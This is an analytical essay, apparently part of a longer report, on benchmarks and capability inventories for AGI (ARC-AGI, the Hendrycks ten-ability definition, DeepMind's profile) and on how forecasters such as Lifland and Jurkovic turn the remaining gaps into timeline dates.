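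None of this would show whether the gap matters in practice. To test that, researchers could give real work with loosely stated goals to two models that are about equally good at most things but far apart on ARC-AGI-3. Sol and Claude Opus 5 were such a pair in July 2026, with nearly equal scores on ARC-AGI-2. If Opus 5 did no better than Sol at unfamiliar work, that would suggest either that Adamczewski's indifference to the gap is justified or that the harness produced most of the difference between the two scores.

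### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize is already planning its next test, ARC-AGI-4. In its post on Astra, it wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself). *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Faisal reports that the launch is planned for the first quarter of 2027 and that the test will focus on the "invention gap", which he describes as tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones.

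Such tasks might not be easy for people. Everyone invents in a small way, by wedging a door with a folded newspaper or making up rules for a game when half the pieces are missing. But few people can produce an idea new to the world, and hardly anyone can do it in a 90-minute session at a testing centre. Only a test of everyday improvisation would continue the series, because original discovery is closer to research mathematics, where AI has recently done better than most people.

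Open-ended tasks are also hard to score. Every ARC benchmark so far has had an automatic check, but an open-ended task has many good answers, including some its designers never thought of. The designers could keep the automatic check by asking players to build a tool from unfamiliar parts and testing whether it works. But a computer could then search through the combinations and succeed without much invention. If human judges rate originality instead, the human baseline will depend on the judges' taste.

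The choice of human baseline also affects whether ARC Prize has changed its standard for AGI. New tests are consistent with Chollet's criterion for AGI as long as regular people pass them, and ARC Prize can show this by publishing the average score of people it didn't select for talent. If most of them fail ARC-AGI-4, an AI's failure on the test will show only that it is less inventive than unusually inventive people.

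## Listing the gaps that remain

ARC Prize writes a new test each time AI passes the last one, so its benchmarks describe only the gap that its designers are currently studying. An inventory instead lists the abilities its designers think general intelligence requires and tests AI on each one. Any ability on which AI falls short of people counts as part of the remaining gap. This can expose weaknesses that no puzzle game would reveal, but the designers have to decide which abilities to include, how well a system must do to pass, and how much weight to give each one.

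### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues built their definition of AGI as such an inventory. Its ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many mental tests and finding which results rise and fall together. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this theory. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that passes everything scores 100%.

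| Ability | Example of a test item | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | tell whether two short tunes are the same | 2 | 4 |
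| Long-term memory storage | name a person met days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil, without making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | react quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Most abilities consist of smaller items with pass marks. A system earns the two points for common sense only if it scores above 85% on a test of everyday physical knowledge and above 80% on a test of everyday moral judgement, with no partial credit. It earns both science points with top grades on American Advanced Placement exams in two of three subjects. Induction uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. A system below the 50th percentile of people gets no points, one between the 50th and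 90th percentiles gets half, and one above the 90th gets them all. The induction points are split equally between patterns shown as pictures and patterns described in words.

Pass marks make the total rise in steps. A system could improve from 60% to 84% on the physical-knowledge test without gaining a point, then gain two points by reaching 86%. A forecaster who watches only the total would miss the earlier progress, just as ARC-AGI-3 scores under 1% did not show how close models were to finishing levels.

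Hendrycks and colleagues relate ARC-AGI-3 to only one item on the list, adaptation, which is worth one point out of a hundred. They test adaptation with a card-sorting task whose rule is unstated and changes without warning. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, but the benchmark may bear on only that one point.

Long-term memory storage is worth ten points, and neither model earned any. The evaluator gives the system new information, lets it go through two days' or a week's worth of other experiences, then tests it in a new session without search tools. In one item, a user mentions that they now weigh 160 pounds instead of 155 and a week later asks for their body mass index. In another, the system learns a made-up cipher and its name, and later has to encrypt a message with it.

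A system could pass some of the sample items without using the ability they are meant to test. One asks it to watch the film *Wicked* and say who took credit for levitating Nessarose, which a model could answer from a plot summary. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their examples as illustrations and advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write similar ones. This makes the inventory harder to train for than a fixed dataset, but two evaluators can arrive at different totals for the same system.

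In August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the well-known 57% describes a model from August 2025, not AI at the end of 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed in the spring that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory if it ran in a harness built for long tasks, but he strongly doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

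### How the weights change the total

If ability *i* has score $s_i$ and weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, the total is

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i s_i$$

Moving some weight from one ability to another changes the total by that weight times the difference between the two scores. GPT-5 scored 100% on mathematics and 0% on memory storage, so moving five percentage points of weight from mathematics to memory lowers its total by five points. Here is what happens to the published scores under other weightings:

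| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Share of GPT-4's gap that GPT-5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% | 41% |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 41% | 74% | 56% |
| 20% for memory storage | 24% | 51% | 35% |
| No weight for knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics | 13% | 40% | 31% |
| Weakest ability only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In each row, the abilities not mentioned share the remaining weight equally. GPT-5 has a perfect score on two abilities and zero on another, so changing the weights could give it any total from 0% to 100%.

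GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting of them can put GPT-4 ahead. The inventory is therefore good evidence that AI improved between the two models, but much weaker evidence of how far AI still has to go, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI. People who reason well on the spot tend to do well at other mental tasks, but this needn't be true of machines. The researchers accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

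Other lists of criteria lead to different conclusions. The consultancy Forrester applied criteria it had written in August 2025 and concluded, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that AGI is already here. It also criticized Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, for judging AGI by a different set of ten requirements that he had named in a bet.

### When the weakest ability sets the score

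Any weighted average lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence doesn't work this way. In people, a poor working memory limits reasoning, and in complex machines the weakest part can limit the whole. He replaces the average with a family of means:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

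When *p* = 1, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more. $M_p$ becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the scores) at *p* = 0 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and it approaches the lowest score when *p* is very negative. Fourati's final measure averages $M_p$ over *p* from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is GPT-5's total in an earlier version of the scores.

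He also applied the idea within each ability, where averaging can also hide failures. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing combines full marks for speech recognition with zeros for rhythm and musical judgement, and the geometric mean of the component scores is close to zero.

Fourati simulated a future model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% on memory storage instead of zero. With the latest published scores, the result depends on the type of mean:

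| | GPT-5 | With 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 15% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |

Under a strict measure, AI can improve at nearly everything for years while its score stays near zero, and then a modest advance in one ability can raise the score by 40 points or more. A trend line through such scores would fail for the same reason as the one through ARC-AGI-3's early results.

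The geometric mean also depends on an arbitrary substitute for zero scores. A single zero would make the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. If he had used 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%, not 15%.

As outside support, he points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, roughly 10% for the ordinary version and 18% for Pro, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. Two matches with two different tests are weak evidence. AI has since closed the gap on ARC-AGI-2, but that is little evidence of whether it can remember a conversation from last week.

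An AI's weakest ability limits it only if the system can't work around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't store anything permanently can keep a whole project in its working memory, and one that can't reliably recall facts can search the web. They expect the memory workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and their tests don't allow it.

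*A bad definition of AGI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls this rule arbitrary. The evaluators turn off search tools for the memory tests but let GPT-5 write out its reasoning before answering, which also uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. The critique adds that the tests assume an AGI will be a single unit like a human mind. It cites a fictional species whose members are no smarter than wolves when alone but as intelligent as people when in packs of four or five. Similarly, an AI built from several limited programs might be generally intelligent but fail tests that don't let its parts help one another.

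Hendrycks and his colleagues can fairly reply that a memory test that allowed a database would mostly test the database. Their rule suits measuring the model's own abilities. The critique is stronger for predicting what AI will be able to do in the world, since an employer won't care whether an assistant remembers a client through its weights or a file.

### DeepMind's profile without a total

Google DeepMind's own inventory, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

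The list by Burnell and colleagues has no separate faculty for mathematics or literacy, which together make up a fifth of the score in the earlier inventory by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 got full marks for both. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, attention and social cognition as separate faculties. They also count movement as a form of generation, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill. Speed is one of the ten abilities in the earlier inventory, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

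Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test the AI on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be hidden from developers, vary in format and difficulty, and pass an independent audit.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same tools.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of people whom the AI outperforms.

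This human baseline is much better defined than most of those described so far, because it covers ordinary adults instead of whoever was available and keeps the whole range of human scores instead of a single number. But nobody has yet applied the full procedure to a real system. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

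The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues don't explicitly argue against an overall score, but they think a serious weakness in any faculty will probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do. An overall score could hide such a weakness. For example, a system that outperforms 99% of people on nine faculties but only 1% on memory would still average 89.

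A profile avoids the choice of weights, but forecasting when AGI will arrive still requires a rule for when the profile is good enough. If the rule is, for example, that a system must beat the median person on all ten faculties, the date depends on the weakest faculty.

The same rule would also exclude most people, because few are above the sample median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, it would be one in eleven. An ordinary adult would also fall short of the maximum score in the earlier inventory, which Hendrycks and his colleagues say represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a degree.

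Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They expect it to become impractical to separate a model from the software around it, especially when companies don't disclose how their systems work. They acknowledge the drawback that a model then seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

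### Which easy gaps have closed

A table of specific tasks is more current than either inventory. Scores from 2025 are best read as minimum estimates of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

| Task and test | Human baseline | AI score | Date of AI score | State of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 60–66% (average person) | 95.8% | Nov. 2026 | closed |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | 100% (official baseline) | 100% or 81%, depending on the harness | Nov. 2026 | closed with one harness |
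| Simple desktop tasks (OSWorld) | 72% | 72.6% | end of 2025 | closed |
| Trick questions (SimpleBench) | 83.7% | 76.4% | Nov. 2025 | 7 points, perhaps closed since |
| Spatial reasoning from images (part of SPACE) | 88.9% | 70.8% | Oct. 2025 | 18 points at that time |
| Remembering new things for days or weeks | 100% by definition | 0% | Oct. 2025 | still open in spring 2026 |
| Household tasks such as making a sandwich | most adults can | not yet | spring 2026 | open |

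**Trick questions.** Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes the test as common-sense questions, some of them tricks, that require understanding space, time or social cues. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 41.7%, 42 points below the human score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro narrowed the gap to seven points in November 2025, according to the SimpleBench leaderboard, and scored 14 points higher than the next-best model.

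The human average comes from only nine people, who answered some of the questions. If their scores typically lie about 12 points from that average, its margin of error is about nine points either way, which is more than the remaining gap. Gemini 3 Pro may therefore already have matched ordinary people, and every model in the ARC-AGI-3 table is newer.

**Seeing.** *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), whose co-author Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition, examines models' weaknesses on the ten-ability inventory one at a time. On part of SPACE, Apple's spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, and GPT-5 scored 70.8% fifteen months later. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of its position in a space, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below the average person's. The best models did hardly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video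 were physically possible.

Khoja and Hiscott suspect that weak visual perception also explains some apparent failures of reasoning. The top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the patterns in words, outscoring most people. An engineer found that enlarging ARC puzzles without changing their logic sharply lowered models' scores, although a person would hardly notice the difference. A single weakness in perception can therefore lower scores for several abilities, and fixing it could close several gaps.

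**Using a computer.** The best AI matched OSWorld's human baseline by the end of 2025, and OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as leading in computer use in September 2026. Yet Todd wrote in the spring that models still often failed at simple web navigation. Both can be right because the baseline is low. People failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and an AI with the same success rate would complete five such tasks in a row only about 20% of the time. People would surely do better on their own computers, with programs they use every day.

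**Knowing what one doesn't know.** Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often, though still more often than people. In spring 2026, *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reported that OpenAI's newer model led in coding and visual puzzles but still struggled to tell what it knew from what it didn't. Anthropic had nearly closed this gap while OpenAI had not, which suggests that the gap is partly a matter of priorities.

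**Learning over weeks.** A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns later has to fit into its context, the text it can take in at once. Todd put the limit at roughly a week of experience. Khoja and Hiscott consider this the most uncertain gap. They expect ordinary engineering to close the others, but think this one needs a breakthrough, probably about as large as the first reasoning models.

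Retained reasoning and automatic summaries helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, so notes can replace some of the missing memory. But a player needs to remember only one small game, while an employee picks up hundreds of unwritten facts about colleagues, customers and past mistakes, often without knowing which ones will matter.

Todd listed making a sandwich and piloting a drone among the things AI couldn't do. Both are examples of the gap in perception and movement that Moravec described, which is the oldest in the table.

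Lists of failures go out of date quickly. Todd also wrote that the leading models couldn't finish Pokémon, a game that children finish, and a few months later GPT-5.6 Sol finished it. His other examples included organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while someone attempts a scam. Both take days or weeks and involve other people, which makes them harder to turn into a benchmark than a video game.

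### What a list leaves out

Basing an inventory on human psychology keeps adversarial selection from inflating the gap, because nobody chose the ten abilities for AI's failure at them. But Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory comes from studying how people's test scores differ, so it can easily miss an ability that nearly every adult has to the same degree. Moravec thought people overlook exactly these abilities. Hendrycks and his colleagues partly make up for this by adding very basic items, such as recognizing everyday objects, but they had to think of those items themselves.

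*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is It That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, argues that nobody in AI has described the range of things people do, so forecasters can't know what remains. Its list of missing abilities, drawn from discussions with researchers, economists and investors, includes setting priorities, deciding when to ask for help, noticing that a plan has stopped working, ignoring irrelevant information and finding an insight worth writing about. The participants knew of no benchmark for judgement, insightful writing or continuous learning. The tests of memory storage have since begun to cover continuous learning.

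The essay opens with a remark by Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend trip to Boston. Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis with Claude. By one measure, AI could already plan trips, because GPT-5 had earned full marks for planning in the ten-ability inventory. One sample question there is to plan a 14-day tour of three cities, given the length of each stay, the available flights and the dates for meeting a friend. Morris's trip comes with no such specification, and a test that states every constraint doesn't measure whether AI can find them out. In the essay's similar example of planning a child's summer, most of the work is finding out what the child likes, when the grandparents are free, and which of its stated wishes the family will give up when they conflict.

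One name on a list can also cover several abilities. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that learning from few examples is one such case. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, infer an ARC rule from two or three examples, and pick up a new job within weeks, but these may be different skills. If they are, AI's success on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of how soon it will learn a job as quickly as a new employee.

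For such reasons, Todd guesses that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI. Burnell and colleagues recommend also testing systems on the real work that people intend to give them, which could reveal items missing from the list. If a system passes every test on the list but still fails at an ordinary office job, evaluators can record each failure and check whether any item should have predicted it. Recurring failures that match no item are good candidates for the next version.

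## From remaining gaps to a date

To turn a list of missing abilities into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how long each gap will take to close and decide whether work on one has to wait for another. The most detailed attempt is the benchmarks-and-gaps model that Lifland and Jurkovic published in *Timelines Forecast* (2025) to support the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimates when AI will saturate one benchmark, then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out.

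Their benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of machine-learning problems that occupy trained professionals for eight hours and that most people couldn't even start. The model also forecasts something short of AGI, which Lifland and Jurkovic call a superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer does in AI research, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough that 5% of the company's computing budget would run 30 copies for every engineer. Only the model's method, not its dates, applies to tests that ordinary people find easy.

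### How the model works

The model starts with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, meaning that it averages 1.5 on five of the seven problems at no more than the cost of a person. The median professional scored 0.66 in eight hours, and a score of 1.5 would beat about 95% of human attempts. The best AI scored about 0.6 in April 2025. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 during 2026, and moving its assumed ceiling by 0.25 shifted the date by about half a year. Each forecaster then used judgement to set a range for the date. Jurkovic's 80% range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

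A system that saturates RE-Bench can write programs of a few hundred lines with feedback from a scoring function. Engineers at AI companies work in far larger codebases, usually without a score. The model divides this difference into seven gaps. Each milestone adds one difficulty to the milestone before it, so an AI has to pass them in order, and the total time is the sum of the times for each gap. The table gives each forecaster's median in months of progress at the 2024 rate. FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff made their own estimates.

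| Gap | What the AI has to add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | month-long projects at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | no tests, only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | the exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
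| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. Lifland expected an AI that saturates RE-Bench to have an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours, and the milestone to require about 90 hours. The gap is five doublings, at roughly three months each. His simulation gave a median of 18 months to close it, with an 80% range of 2 to 144 months.

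The other gap sizes are mostly guesses combined with some arithmetic. For feedback loops, Lifland started from best-of-K, a technique in which the AI makes several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. He guessed that removing it would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10 because many real tasks offer even less feedback, then kept only 10% to 50% of the result because an AI that can handle huge projects would already have learned much of the skill. The language model o3-mini combined these ranges into an estimate of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him.

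Jurkovic also looked for a measurement of how far AI lags on messy tasks. In early 2025, the best success rate on METR's messier tasks of under an hour was about 60%, a level AI had passed on cleaner tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. Forecasters could also measure such lags on easy tasks, wherever a test has both a clean and a messy version. These measurements are better evidence than a guess about how hard the missing ability ought to be.

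The last step allows for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. They expected algorithmic progress to run 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 once AI saturates RE-Bench. By the time a superhuman coder arrives, Lifland expected it to run 8.5 times as fast, with exponential growth in between. If the gaps add up to *G* months and the algorithmic speed rises from $v_0$ to $v_1$, the calendar time is

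$$T = G\int_0^1 \frac{2}{1+v_0\,(v_1/v_0)^u}\,du$$

where *u* is the share of the gap that AI has already crossed. With *G* = 42.5, $v_0$ = 1.2 and $v_1$ = 8.5, *T* is 21.5 months, so the speed-up removes half the wait. Counting from the end of 2026, that gives the autumn of 2028. Lifland's full simulation draws every input from its range and includes smaller adjustments, such as slower growth in computing power from 2029. Its median was December 2028.

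Jurkovic's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2027, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2044. FutureSearch's was 2032, with a range from 2026 to beyond 2050. When the forecasters also considered factors outside the model, the medians moved to 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

FutureSearch used the same dates as Lifland for saturating RE-Bench, so they disagree about the gaps. Dan Schwarz, who took part in the FutureSearch forecast, compared its estimates with the average of the other two forecasts. FutureSearch allowed 14 months more for feedback loops, 10 more for unlisted difficulties, 8 more for large codebases and 7 more for cost and speed. It was more optimistic only on the time horizon, by about four months.

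The main disagreement was over feedback. Developers train AI with ratings from people or other models, or with automatic tests. Schwarz argued that if a software task takes a person six months, developers are unlikely to need much less than six months to build an AI that can do it, because producing examples or checking results takes that long. He also thought that changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase might be a different kind of task from making a small change, and might require developers to create artificial training data. He expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, whereas the others relied on a trend of fiftyfold a year. He thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was communication among many AI agents dividing up a project.

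The argument about feedback is strong if a skill can be learned only from long tasks, but weak if practice on short tasks with clear scores carries over to long ones, which Lifland and Jurkovic thought likely. How much a closed gap on ARC-AGI-3 should change a forecast also depends on whether skills carry over, because every game in it has an automatic check for success, while a task like planning a child's summer does not.

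### Three gaps and four dates

Assuming that gaps close in sequence rather than in parallel can move the estimated date more than most disagreements over the size of a single gap. So can assuming that the sizes of the gaps are correlated.

Suppose an AI has saturated a test of easy tasks and still lacks three things. It can't remember what it learned last month, it doesn't notice when a plan has stopped working, and it can't tell from a video whether an event is physically possible. A forecaster gives each gap a median of 12 months and an 80% range of 4 to 36, and assumes that the logarithm of each duration follows a normal distribution. These inputs support four different dates:

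| How the gaps close | Median, months | 80% range | Chance that all close within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, independent | 45 | 22 to 91 | 12% |
| One after another, perfectly correlated | 36 | 12 to 108 | 32% |
| In parallel, independent | 24 | 11 to 57 | 49% |
| In parallel, perfectly correlated | 12 | 4 to 36 | 79% |

If the three gaps close one after another and their times are perfectly correlated, then when one takes 20 months, they all do, and the forecaster can multiply by three. If the gaps close in parallel, the date depends on the slowest one. Let $F(t)$ be the chance that one gap closes within $t$ months. If the closing times are independent, the chance that all three gaps close by then is $F(t)^3$, which equals one half when $F(t)$ is 0.794, at about 24 months.

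The distribution of the sum of independent gaps has no simple formula, but a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation approximates it well. Each gap has a mean of 17.3 months and a standard deviation of 18.1, so the sum of three has a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 31.3, which gives a median of about 45 months. This is nine months more than three times the single-gap median of 12, because a gap can close at most 12 months earlier than its median but can close years later. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the three takes longer than 36 months.

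The forecast depends more on whether developers work on the gaps in sequence or in parallel than on the estimate for any single gap. Changing one median from 12 months to 15 adds between three and four months to the 45-month forecast, and doubling it to 24 adds about 14. Working on the gaps in parallel instead of in sequence removes about 20. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their time working out whether the AI needs one ability before developers can work on the next.

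The chance of an early date also depends on how correlated the gaps are. If the gaps close in sequence, the chance that all three close within a year is 10% if they are perfectly correlated and under 1% if they are independent. Real gaps are probably somewhere in between, because more computing power and better training methods help with nearly everything, and a single weakness in perception can hold down several abilities at once. Lifland and Jurkovic drew their samples with a positive correlation for the same reason. Their assumption that the gaps close in a strict order is easier to dispute, because a company can work on cost, large codebases and vague instructions at the same time. Their method partly allows for this by counting only the time that remains after the previous milestone, but the size of each gap then depends on a guess about how much of the work is already done.

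### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model's mathematics. One target was the growth of the time horizon. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for all later doublings is

$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{0.1}=45\ \text{months}$$

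even if there are infinitely many of them. On this curve, AI reaches any time horizon whatever within 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a fraction of a second. The starting point and the target normally decide a forecast of this kind, and here they hardly matter. titotal found little reason to choose this particular curve and showed that others fit METR's data about equally well.

titotal also ran the speed-up formula backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. A further objection concerns the first step. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal on the forum LessWrong, repeats the finding that the simulated dates for saturating RE-Bench differ a lot from the fitted curve. The simulation drew on the forecasters' own ranges,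 so the curve, the part of this step closest to data analysis, did not set the date.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepted that its original model had "important limitations and a few outright errors" but disagreed that it was bad. It argued that forecasters who refuse to model have only their intuition, and that combining intuition with a model is better. It compared its work to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people without predicting the course of a war.

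The explicit model is useful because it let Schwarz say exactly where he disagreed and by how many months, which he couldn't have done with only a date. But corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in a companion model, which uses only time horizons, from August 2027 to November 2029. If correcting errors can move a date by more than two years, the forecast isn't precise enough for the month to mean much.

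The forecast from the benchmarks-and-gaps model moved less. Lifland's May 2025 revision moved its median from December 2028 to March 2030, a delay of 15 months. About eight of those months came from better modeling of diminishing returns, meaning that each research advance tends to take more effort than the last. Lifland did not change the sizes of the gaps.

### How the dates have moved

The project later changed its milestones as well as its dates. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, which is a lower bar than the superhuman coder. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, which the project calls AGI in its charts, is at least as good as the best human experts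 at virtually every cognitive task.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland (model) | superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | Lifland (model) | superhuman coder | March 2030 |
| start of 2026 | Lifland | automated coder | early 2032 |
| start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | automated coder | mid-2030 |
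| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | automated coder | mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | superhuman AI researcher | probably during 2027 |
| November 2026 | the same group | top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the April forecast, mainly because it modelled the research speed-up differently. It used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be, instead of adding up a list of gaps.

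By April 2026, the dates were moving earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In the summer, the project estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, up from 65% in its first review.

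In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

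The old benchmarks-and-gaps formula gives a similar answer. With Lifland's medians from 2025, an overall speed of 1.7 means AI has crossed about 35% of the gap and has ten months to go, so a superhuman coder would arrive around September 2027. The ends of METR's range give spring 2027 and spring 2028, if AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on one estimate for one company.

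Lifland and colleagues support their date with several other extrapolations, with dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. These extrapolations are far from independent, because several of them rely on the METR estimate or on what Anthropic has published about its own staff and automation. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that people may overstate how much AI helps them.

The biggest changes, the delay at the end of 2025 and the jump forward in November 2026, both came from estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Faster research should do more to close gaps in memory or planning, which developers can work on in software, than gaps in physical skill, which require building and testing robots.

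### A date from the ability inventory

A forecaster can also start from a list of abilities and judge what each missing one would require. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott did this for the ten-ability definition of AGI. They sorted advances into three sizes: ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" comparable to the first reasoning models, and a paradigm shift comparable to pretrained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

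On this scale, memory storage needed a standard breakthrough, while the other gaps needed only ordinary engineering. They cited Sesame AI, a small company whose voice models outperformed those of the leading laboratories, as a sign that the large companies hadn't made hearing a priority. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

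The evidence from 2026 supports their judgement on reasoning. They named ARC as a remaining weakness and expected steady improvement to fix it, and AI has since closed the gap on ARC-AGI-2. They suspected that poor perception was the cause, but on ARC-AGI-3, lost reasoning also mattered a great deal.

The judgement that made-up answers are an easy gap to close looks only partly right. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on this problem suggested that ordinary engineering could fix it, but OpenAI's models still had it in spring 2026. Knowing that a gap is easy to close therefore isn't enough to predict when it will close, because a company may put other work first.

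The judgement about memory storage matters most, and it remains unsettled. Nothing since their essay clearly amounts to the breakthrough they described, because the definition counts automatic summaries and retained reasoning as workarounds. For vision, hearing and speed, the inventory has no scores newer than GPT-5's.

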